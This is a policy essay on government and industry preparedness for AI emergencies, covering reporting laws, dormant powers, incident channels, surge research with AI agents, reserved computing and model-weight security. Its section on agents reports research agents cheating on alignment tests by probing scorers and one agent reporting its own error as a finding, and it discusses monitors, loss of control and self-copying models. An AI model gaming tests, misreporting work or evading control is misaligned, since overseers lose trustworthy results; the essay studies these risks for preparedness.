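| Whistleblower protection | The law protects staff who report a serious danger even if their company has broken no law | Staff may see a danger before officials do |
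| Flexible definitions | An agency decides which models a law covers and updates the list | Fixed thresholds soon become obsolete |
| Evaluation | Governments fund their own testing bodies and encourage independent ones | Testers learn by testing |
| Security | The government sets voluntary standards and favours contractors that meet them | A government cannot control a model that a rival has stolen |
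| Hiring | Agencies pay more, hire faster and set up a reserve of outside experts | Experts are hard to find at short notice |

A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, shows why definitions need to be flexible. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after legislators passed it in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost under $6 million. A legislature would have to pass a new law to correct such a threshold, but an agency could revise it much faster. However, this would give unelected officials more power over an important industry.

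Reporting can take very little work. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. But the rule depended on an executive order, and officials abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order. A reporting duty written into a statute would have been harder to remove.

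### Whether a 5 per cent chance justifies almost any spending

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this preparation. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being useless, a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify its cost a thousand times over.

That depends on the size of the benefit. A measure with a 5 per cent chance of success breaks even on average if success is worth 20 times its cost. For the average return to be 1,000 times the cost, success must be worth 20,000 times the cost.

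Raising the American testing center's budget to the British level would cost an extra $70 million a year. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and the extra money has a 5 per cent chance of helping. The spending breaks even if, when it helps, it cuts that year's chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 70,000. To repay its cost a thousandfold, it would have to cut the chance by 1.4 percentage points, which is a much bolder claim. A $10 billion programme with the same chance of helping would need a cut of 0.2 percentage points just to break even.

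The argument therefore strongly supports cheap measures, but not unlimited spending. Governments also have to choose between measures. A measure with a 5 per cent chance of working is a poor choice if the same specialists could work on one with a 50 per cent chance, and a legislature that uses up its political support on one bill may be unable to pass the next.

A measure that fails to help may also do harm. For example, foreign spies might steal a badly protected collection of safety reports. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but even a modest risk of harm matters when the chance of benefit is only 5 per cent. If such a measure also had a 50 per cent chance of causing a harm one-tenth as large as the benefit of success, the expected harm would cancel the expected benefit, even before counting the measure's cost.

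### The option argument for waiting

The same reasoning can support delaying new laws. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organisation, Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting* that regulators already hold a real option, because they can keep their authority in reserve until they know more. Acting early gives up some of that flexibility, so the benefits of a new rule should outweigh this loss as well as its direct costs.

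Winter and Bullock agree that early rules often fit badly. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. The disagreement is over whether a government must pay to keep open the option to act later. Rinehart thinks the government already has most of what it needs, including consumer protection law, the power to recall products, and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

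These existing powers work best against familiar harms such as fraud and are less useful against a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They believe a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning.

Rinehart also writes that detection matters more than prevention if the concern is existential risk. That is a reason to require reporting, though he thinks any rules for speculative risks should be federal. His argument for waiting applies more strongly to detailed safety rules than to requiring companies to tell the government what they have found.

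### How a dormant legal power works

A *dormant legal power* is a power that a legislature grants in advance but officials may use only in specified circumstances. The law has to settle who may activate the power, under what conditions, how long it lasts and who reviews its use.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations only when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers present them to Parliament if both houses have not approved them by then.

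The American National Emergencies Act of 1976 is looser. It does not define an emergency, and the president alone can declare one and renew it every year. Congress can end an emergency against the president's wishes only with enough votes to override a veto. Presidents have kept an emergency over Iran in force since 1979.

A legal power over AI could follow the British pattern. For example, a minister might be able to suspend public access to a model for 30 days if the national testing body certified that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company could appeal to a court within a week, and only the legislature could extend the suspension. Requiring certification would take longer than letting the minister decide alone, but it would make the power harder to use against a political opponent. The court would review the suspension after it began, so the review would not delay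 an urgent decision.

A *conditional rule* takes effect when its trigger occurs, without an official having to activate it. For example, a rule could require tighter security once a model passes a certain score on a test of hacking ability. Winter and Bullock favour such rules. People who disagree about whether a danger is close can still agree on what should happen if it appears. Conditional rules are also harder to abuse because they leave officials less discretion, but they cover only dangers that their drafters foresaw.

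Critics of prepared powers fear that officials who have them will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that most of the proposed measures gather information rather than restrict anyone.

The paper leaves wider emergency powers out of its proposals because of the risk of abuse. It cites a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), in which it says the government appeared to be punishing the company for its lawful position in a contract negotiation. The government took or threatened steps that might be needed in a real emergency, such as excluding Anthropic from military supply chains and forcing it to change a model.

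Their caution is reasonable, but it leaves the option incomplete. A government with excellent information but no authority to act would have to ask the legislature for new powers during the crisis, and frightened legislators might grant broader powers than they would in calmer times. A narrow dormant power that expired quickly would reduce that risk if courts and legislators enforced its limits.

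The independence of the body that certifies the danger also matters. A reader responding to Bullock noted that a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling lets the president dismiss at will the members of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles many technology cases. If the president could also dismiss the heads of the testing body, requiring its agreement would be a weak safeguard.

### State reporting laws as a first stage

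California and New York have already passed some of the reporting measures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the two states' laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives New York's revenue threshold and its fine for a first violation, as well as California's 15-day deadline.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
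|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Companies that must publish a safety framework | Large developers of advanced models, with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same revenue threshold |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a repeat |

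Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audit requirement begins in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These laws are a low-cost first stage because they mostly require companies to publish documents that many of them already write. After a warning shot, they would help officials find out what happened, check whether the company had followed its published framework, and fine it if it had not. California and New York could not use them to order a company to withdraw a model or stop training one. A $1 million fine is also only 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company above the threshold.

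The reporting deadlines might not suit the incident either. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. California's 24-hour deadline is for threats of death or serious injury, so a similar attack would probably fall under the 15-day deadline, if the law covered it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

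A company can also weaken the framework that the law requires it to follow. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying that it could not solve a collective problem alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should write such commitments into binding rules.

People who want strict rules now worry that lighter laws will displace them by letting politicians claim to have dealt with the problem. California partly supports this worry, since SB 53 became law a year after the governor vetoed the more demanding SB 1047. Illinois is evidence against it, because its legislators built on the earlier disclosure laws by adding audits. Three states are too few to settle the question.

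Winter and Bullock reply that supporters of strict rules should back the essay's proposals anyway, because some strict rules, such as an international ban on advanced AI development, have no realistic chance of being adopted soon. But political opinion can change quickly. In September 2026, five months after the essay appeared, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown to improve safety. OpenAI's chief scientist advocated "voluntary slowdowns" until companies had shared safety standards, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

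The essay also opposes removing the state laws before a federal law can replace them. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules. The ban would have removed an existing option without creating another. Winter and Bullock would prefer uniform federal rules, but they want Congress to pass them at the same time as it overrides the state laws.

### What an emergency plan contains

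A legal power is of little use if nobody knows when to invoke it. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that governments and companies did not agree on which warning signs to look for.

The study recommends a shared definition, criteria for detecting an incident, and rules for passing a warning upwards. Developers should rehearse those rules and prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system. Containment may fail if the system has already gained control of substantial resources, so it has to start early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the warning signs of lost control. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways to contain the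 system remain, so a government that waited until then would have few options left.

An earlier proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), gives more practical detail. It divides the task into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials and responding. In one scenario, employees worry that an AI system is speeding up its own development but do not know whom to tell. Elsewhere in the paper, a junior official receives a warning and cannot find anyone senior who understands it.

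They recommended regular interviews with company staff, a hotline answered by trained people, and government inspectors based at the companies. A written plan would contain flowcharts, triggers, and the contact details of officials, AI companies and computing providers. In the first 48 hours after signs of runaway AI progress, the government would halt work on the system, secure the model against theft, and bring together AI and security experts.

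The plan does not identify the law under which officials would halt the work. It also relied partly on reports required by the Biden executive order, which is no longer in force. Its procedures remain useful, but a government would need to match each step with a current legal power and a named official.

China has gone further than the United States in making AI part of its general emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. They follow the four phases China uses for other disasters: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

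Zhang and colleagues find that this system mainly addresses harmful content and ordinary security failures. They propose that developers test for catastrophic capabilities at set intervals and decide in advance which safeguards each result would require. Chinese regulators have shown they can act quickly. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, they restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. This response is weaker evidence of how they would handle a private developer that resisted, or a system already outside anyone's control. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work covers what to do once control is lost.

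### Agreeing responses among companies

Most company safety policies describe what the company will do about its own models. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies leave out how companies would respond to each other. If one developer's model copied itself onto outside servers, cloud providers might have to close accounts while rival developers checked their own systems for the same fault. The companies might not have discussed these steps before the crisis.

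Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. Companies with good plans might gain easier access to government contracts, and a company might lose a bond if it failed to act as promised.

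The case for doing this beforehand rests partly on experiments about climate change. When people did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, they stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they all wanted to. Each person expected the others to hold back. A registry can reduce uncertainty about what others will do, though it cannot reveal the threshold for an AI disaster.

Companies may file impressive plans that they cannot carry out, so the registry would need exercises to test them. It would also have to keep the plans secure, because they could help an attacker. Winter and Bullock suggest that governments clarify that companies can share certain safety information without breaking competition law. Voluntary cooperation has been difficult even on a smaller scale. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly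 agreed in 2026 to test each other's public models.

### The US–China incident channel

Some incidents will cross borders before anyone understands them. If AI agents running on American servers attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical wording that both governments published. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

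Earlier channels between the United States and China have a poor record. China did not answer American calls after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese jet and an American military aircraft collided in 2001. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an existing military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is far too slow for a fast-moving cyberattack. The people on the call may also lack the expertise to judge what has happened.

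Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok interviewed, says the channel needs named contacts, an agreed way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. The two governments must accept that they share some vulnerabilities, but they do not have to trust each other. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that past mechanisms lasted when officials met regularly and kept the subject narrow. Companies also need a way to feed information into the channel, because they will often know about an incident before either government does.

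R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports such talks but warns that they could drift towards enforceable limits on American AI. That is a reason to keep the incident channel separate from any negotiation over limits. Separation would also help keep the channel open if the negotiations collapsed.

### Exercises

RAND has run the largest known series of exercises on AI emergencies. By October 2025, it had run nine scenarios 52 times in two-hour sessions, according to Girven, who works on the project. These came to just over 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 people per session. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers and recommended a response to an AI crisis. RAND ran another, involving an AI-designed virus, ten times with 119 participants, including senior officials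 (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that Canada's government co-hosted with a research organisation in 2025. Such exercises can familiarise officials with the problem and expose disagreements. The participants in this one worked out what a government should do rather than carrying out an existing plan. No published exercise appears to have tested whether a real AI emergency plan works from the first report to the final order.

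Such a test need not be expensive. A company could send a simulated incident report to a state office on a Saturday night. Observers would time how long the report took to reach someone with authority to act, and check whether that person knew which legal power to use. The United States and China could test their channel the same way, with an unscheduled call each month.

### Applying the readiness tests

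| Test | Reporting duties | Dormant powers | Emergency plans and incident channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the government pay for beforehand? | A law and a secure office to receive reports | Little money, but enough political support to pass a law | Planning staff, exercises and agreed contacts |
| How fast does it decay? | A statute lasts, but its definitions can become obsolete within months | The power lasts, but its trigger may stop fitting newer models | Contacts can go out of date within months, and a political dispute can close a channel at once |
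| Does ordinary work keep it in practice? | Yes, if officials read and question routine reports | No, so officials must rehearse it | Partly, if people use them for minor incidents |
| How long does activation take? | From 24 hours to 15 days under current state laws | Possibly hours or days, compared with months or years for a new law | Minutes or hours if someone answers, and otherwise possibly days |

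Dormant powers save the most time for the least money, but they are the hardest of the three to obtain and the most dangerous if designed badly. Reporting duties are easier to pass and give officials some of the evidence they need to choose a sensible trigger. A legislature could therefore begin with reporting and then add a narrow power to suspend a model, which would expire after two or three years so that legislators had to reconsider the trigger before renewing it. A suspension order would still work only if someone could shut the model down, and it would not stop a thief who already had a copy.

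## AI safety research that could be expanded quickly

A government that suspends a dangerous model gains time, but it still has to find out what went wrong and whether a repair works. The research needed to do that may not exist yet. After a warning shot, politicians might offer large sums for it, so it matters whether a small research programme can grow on demand.

### Parallel and sequential research

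Some research splits into tasks that people can do at the same time. For example, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, can break its internal activity into thousands of recurring patterns and describe each one separately. A hundred people can describe these patterns almost a hundred times as fast as one person, because nobody has to wait for anyone else's result.

In sequential research, each step depends on the result of the last. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model that has learned to be honest stays honest after further training for other work. The team has to finish the honesty training, run the later training, test the model, work out why it became less honest, if it did, and start again with a better method. If each round takes two months, five rounds take ten months, however many people the sponsor hires.

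Most programmes contain both sequential and parallel work. If the sequential part takes *S* months and the rest would take one team *P* months, then *n* teams need about *S* + *P*/*n* months. With 3 months of sequential work and 24 of parallel work, one team needs 27 months, eight teams need 6, and 24 teams need 4. The first seven extra teams save 21 months, and the next 16 save only two. Adding teams cannot reduce the total below *S* months, a limit described by Amdahl's law in computer science.

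The formula overstates the gains from rapid expansion, because experienced staff have to stop their own research to train newcomers. Money can shorten the sequential part slightly. A well-funded sponsor can start the three experiments most likely to come next before the current one ends, then discard two of them.

### What a small early programme leaves behind

A programme that starts before the emergency can leave behind four things that a larger one needs. New models affect each of them differently.

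| What remains | Use in an expansion | Effect of a new generation of models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained supervisors | They choose the questions and know which results to doubt | Their judgement lasts if they keep working with new models |
| Code and datasets | Newcomers can start experiments in days | Code needs repairs, and datasets become too easy |
| Measures of success | People can tell quickly whether an idea worked | Models reach the top score or find ways to cheat |
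| A list of experiments ready to run | Many teams can start at once without duplicating work | Some entries become obsolete, but others become more promising |

Supervisors also have know-how that no archive preserves. Measures of success probably go out of date fastest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI systems can reproduce published research from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

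Records of failed experiments can become more useful over time. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026), which tested AI agents as alignment researchers, reports that methods based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) mostly failed on small models but might work on more capable ones. A team that had kept records of those experiments could rerun them on each new model.

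### AI agents as surge capacity

An AI agent can work through a long task with little supervision, and a company can start a thousand copies in an afternoon. Agents therefore offer surge capacity that no reserve of people can match, at least for work that can be done in parallel.

Wen and colleagues gave agents a problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*, which stands in for the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people. A small model labels some examples, often wrongly, and the researcher has to train a larger model on those labels. The score runs from 0, if the larger model does no better than the small one, to 1, if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

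In a later trial, Anthropic asked Claude to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training.

| | Weak-to-strong supervision | Ten alignment failures | Early Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time or cost | Nine agents, five days, about $18,000 | More than 150 attempts in one run on deception | 60 hours, more than 50 methods |
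| Agents' result | Score of 0.97 | Closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, and 85 per cent on deception | Closed 65 per cent of the gap |
| Comparison | 0.23 for two researchers in seven days | 20 per cent on deception for six researchers | 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 |
| Human share | Chose the problem, built the tests and gave each agent a direction | Chose the failures, tests and rules | Chose the model and the goal |

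Neither trial compared agents and people under equal conditions. In the first, the two researchers tuned four existing methods. The agents could invent new methods and submit unlimited answers for scoring, and they worked for a combined 800 hours. In the second, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods but could not test and revise them. The trials are stronger evidence that agents can do this work cheaply than that they outperform people.

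The results carried over unevenly to other tasks and models. The best weak-to-strong method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The method gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The later results are more encouraging, since the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on. But Anthropic did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive later training. Even a thousand agents could not answer that question in a week, because the work is sequential.

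People contributed more than the little time they spent might suggest. Agents given different research directions did much better than agents left to choose their own, which mostly chose the same few ideas, such as having a model learn from its own answers. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main limit on alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good tests. That makes measures of success the most valuable thing for a funder to prepare.

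The first trial cost about $22 per agent-hour. At that price, 1,000 agents could work around the clock for 30 days for about $16 million. They would suit problems where a test can identify successful attempts. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of working, 50 independent attempts have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The agents would be less suited to long sequential tasks, because an agent that makes the right choice 95 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of making 20 right choices in a row.

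Agents are getting better at choosing the next step in a research project. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choices with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

Even perfect choices would not make the experiments run faster. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's estimate implied about 40 times as fast.

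### How much research agents already do

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March. The estimate, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research but did no part of it fully autonomously.

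The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built a "research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks under human direction. Its agents put in 3.1 workdays for each human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Outside evaluators also find that agents help a great deal but still need people. METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 and judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, according to a summary by Globaia. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, which contributed mainly by helping human researchers. Early results from the research group Epoch AI suggest that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development (Owen, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

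Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That result is consistent with Anthropic's 26 per cent, because a system can lead a piece of work that people later correct. Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task that a model could usually do, so the test leaves out some successes.

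An error in the October round shows why agents need supervisors. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models under study. As a result, 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A thousand unsupervised agents could produce many false findings like this in a month.

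### Using AI to study whether AI can be trusted

Some agents cheated in both alignment trials. In the weak-to-strong trial, they ran the coding answers to see which were correct, which let them ignore the weak teacher. They also found the right answers by changing individual ones and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and after they patched the tests, the agents found new ones. In the later trial, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent.

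A low rate of cheating can still spoil the results, because sponsors keep the methods with the highest scores and cheating produces high scores. If 1,000 attempts included 24 cases of cheating, the monitor missed two, and five honest methods scored as well as those two, then two of the seven best methods would be worthless. Testing all seven on problems the agents have never seen would probably expose the two.

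The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, so it could share faults with the agents it was checking. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

The emergency that creates the need for the reserve could also make its agents unusable. If the warning shot involved the model that was doing the research, its developer might have to switch it off, or people might not believe its findings. A sponsor can reduce this risk by preparing to use models from a second developer, planting known faults to see whether the agents report them, and having people repeat the most important experiments.

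It also helps to give agents problems whose answers are easier for people to check than to find. Wen and colleagues verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to devise them, but they expect agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

### Reserved computing

Agents and experiments both need specialised chips, and other customers may already have rented all of them when an emergency begins. A government could own or lease a reserve. A cloud company could promise, for a fee, to free up chips on request, and a group of universities or charities could hold a smaller reserve for independent researchers.

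An AI company could also promise to move its own chips to safety research after a trigger. Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research computing for safety in a sample week in July 2026, not counting work that advanced safety and capability equally. Raising that share to 20 per cent would more than triple it. In a year without a trigger, the promise would cost almost nothing, because the company would keep using the chips for other work. But after a trigger, the company would have to delay some of that work, so an outside body should be able to enforce the promise. Outsiders with their own chips would still need the company's permission to study a closed model.

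Idle chips are expensive. In mid-October 2026, customers paid an average of $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, an older Nvidia chip, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renting 1,000 of them for a year at that price would cost

1,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.74 = $24 million.

The newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour to rent in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, a thousand would cost about $83 million a year.

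Renting the chips out with a right of recall lowers the cost of holding them. Suppose renters who agree to leave at a day's notice pay 70 per cent of the normal rent and keep the H100s busy 90 per cent of the time. They would pay 0.7 × 0.9 × $24 million = $15.1 million, leaving a carrying cost of $8.9 million. With the earlier invented figures (a 3 per cent yearly chance of an emergency, a 0.8 chance of working and a benefit of $2 billion a month), an idle reserve would pay for itself if it brought useful results forward by about 15 days, and a rented-out reserve would do so at just under six days.

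The American vaccine plants struggled to attract customers because those customers might have to leave in an emergency. Computing is easier to interrupt, because someone borrowing chips can save a half-finished training run and resume it elsewhere, whereas a half-finished batch of vaccine may be lost. The owner should still occasionally recall the chips without warning to check that borrowers return them on time.

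The main benefit of a reserve is certainty of supply, so it makes sense only if chips would be hard to rent in an emergency. Renting 1,000 H100s for two months would cost $4 million at the October price, or $12 million if the price tripled, and even the higher figure is half the yearly cost of keeping them idle.

A long lease also protects the buyer from rising prices. Spot rents for B200s, the prices for immediate use, rose 28 per cent between May and November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (TMTPost). Prices for new two-year contracts rose 14 per cent. But rents for older chips rose much less than B200 rents, so a sponsor who signs a long lease may end up with equipment that researchers no longer want.

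### Whether to spend early or save

If agents can do a month of research in a few days, a funder might do better to save its money until they improve. The same $22 could buy much more useful work from a later model, and research on today's models may not apply to the dangerous ones. The philosopher Toby Ord made part of this argument in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), writing that people see a problem more clearly as it approaches, so work done long beforehand often misses its target. But he also argued that some work is best done early, including setting a field's direction, attracting people to it and improving their skills.

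Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015) adds that, because nobody knows when the danger will arrive, funders should give extra weight to scenarios in which it comes soon, even if they are less likely. Only work that has already begun can help in those scenarios, and if the danger comes later, many more people will probably have worked on it by then, so one more researcher will make less difference. In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled the best spending schedule and tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent.

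These works predate AI agents that can do research. Such agents strengthen the case for saving money to spend later, but only for work that can be done in parallel. Later spending cannot make up for lost time on work that must be done in sequence. If AI progress is now twice as fast, a two-year project that starts today will end after as much progress as used to take four years.

Agents also need tests and supervisors. Suppose $10 million buys 10 units of research today and will buy 50 in two years, but half of the later work will be unusable unless someone has already built good tests and trained people to check the results. A funder would get 10 units by spending everything now, 25 by saving everything, and 40 by spending $2 million on preparation and saving the rest. Preparation would be worth buying at any price below $5 million. If the emergency came after one year, only the funder who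 had prepared would have both money left and a programme ready to use it.

The best early purchases are long sequential projects, good tests and trained supervisors. Large batches of similar experiments can wait, unless their results would change what the funder does next. Saving for these experiments works only if the money remains available and the funder has agreed on a trigger for spending it. Without a trigger, the funder could keep delaying, because better models will always seem to be a few months away.

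### Applying the readiness tests

The periods in the table are rough judgements.

| Test | Research programme | AI agents | Reserved computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the buyer pay for beforehand? | Supervisors, tests and a list of experiments | Access to models, tests that resist cheating, and monitors | A lease or a right of recall |
| How fast does it decay? | Tests can become obsolete within a year, but supervisors' judgement lasts longer | Newer models do more, but each one needs new checks | Two to three years |
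| Does ordinary work keep it in practice? | Yes, if staff study the newest models | Yes, for well-defined research | Yes, if the owner lends the chips and practises recalling them |
| How long does activation take? | Weeks or months for parallel work, while sequential work can hardly speed up | Hours to start and days to produce a result | About a day with a working right of recall, and otherwise possibly weeks |

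A funder could test its warm-standby capacity by recalling some of the chips it has lent out, starting 100 agents on an unfamiliar safety problem, and giving the supervisors a week to decide which results they would act on. If the supervisors could check the work of only 20 agents, paying for 1,000 in an emergency would mostly produce unchecked results.

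## Data-centre security, shutdown systems and verification equipment

A funder can start a hundred research agents in an afternoon, but nobody can shield a finished building or add a circuit to a finished chip that quickly. Security, chip controls and inspection equipment all have parts that take years to make. Each also has a cheaper early stage that a funder can buy without committing to the rest.

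| Capacity | Cheaper early stage | Expensive later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Security against the strongest states | Standards, choice of site, space left for shielding | Shielded buildings, new chips, vetted staff, slower research |
| Controls built into chips | A secret key in each chip and a dormant feature | Replacing the chips that lack them |
| Checks on an international agreement | Prototypes and a pilot inspection | Equipment at every large data centre and permanent inspectors |
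| Shutdown | A list of running jobs and a tested stop command | Idle computing and interrupted services |

### Protecting model weights from the strongest states

A model's *weights* are the numbers its developer adjusts during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model independently and remove its safeguards. RAND researchers mapped 38 ways to attack weights and proposed five security levels, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Current best practice at the leading AI companies falls short of the highest level, SL5.

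Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that SL5 should stop an attacker resembling a team of 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, using access that a state has built up over decades. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of choosing to. This gives companies an option to expand, since they can prepare for SL5 without adopting it. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

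Scaling up in six months is realistic only if the parts that take longest to build already exist. Rooms that hold the weights need continuous walls, floor and ceiling, normally without windows, and shielding against radio signals, because a spy can extract information from a computer's electromagnetic emissions. The racks need a further enclosure that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include this protection in the original design as far as possible. Ordinary data-centre standards rarely recommend enough of it outside classified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, so a company that follows them will probably build rooms with too little shielding.

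The location of the buildings matters too. An SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, and the model weights sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single site, where hardware limits how fast data can leave. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is one megabit a second, a thief who controlled every computer inside would still need about 185 days to send them out. The limit also makes it hard to split a training run between sites, because staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. A company that has spread its computing across the country might therefore have to build again elsewhere.

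Chips need a protected store for secret keys, memory that the host computer cannot read, and encrypted links to other chips. Designers must include these features before *tapeout*, when the finished design goes to the factory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of this protection, but part of it depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs are not designed to resist physical attacks.

Staff also have to pass vetting, and only those with the highest of five clearances may enter the protected rooms unescorted. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help. If staff needed Top Secret clearances, some of which take longer than six months, waiting until the day of activation to start vetting could be enough to miss the target.

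At least one requirement has no known solution. Outside data can carry hidden instructions that corrupt a model, and the best available screening does not stop a sophisticated attacker. Six months is therefore still an untested goal.

### The cost of leaving room for SL5

The Institute for Security and Technology's description of the project gives no price for SL5, but an invented example shows why a company might still prepare for it. Installing all the shielding during a data centre's construction would cost $500 million. Leaving space and building in stronger floors and separate power lines would cost $100 million, and completing the work later would cost another $600 million. Converting an ordinary building later would cost $3 billion.

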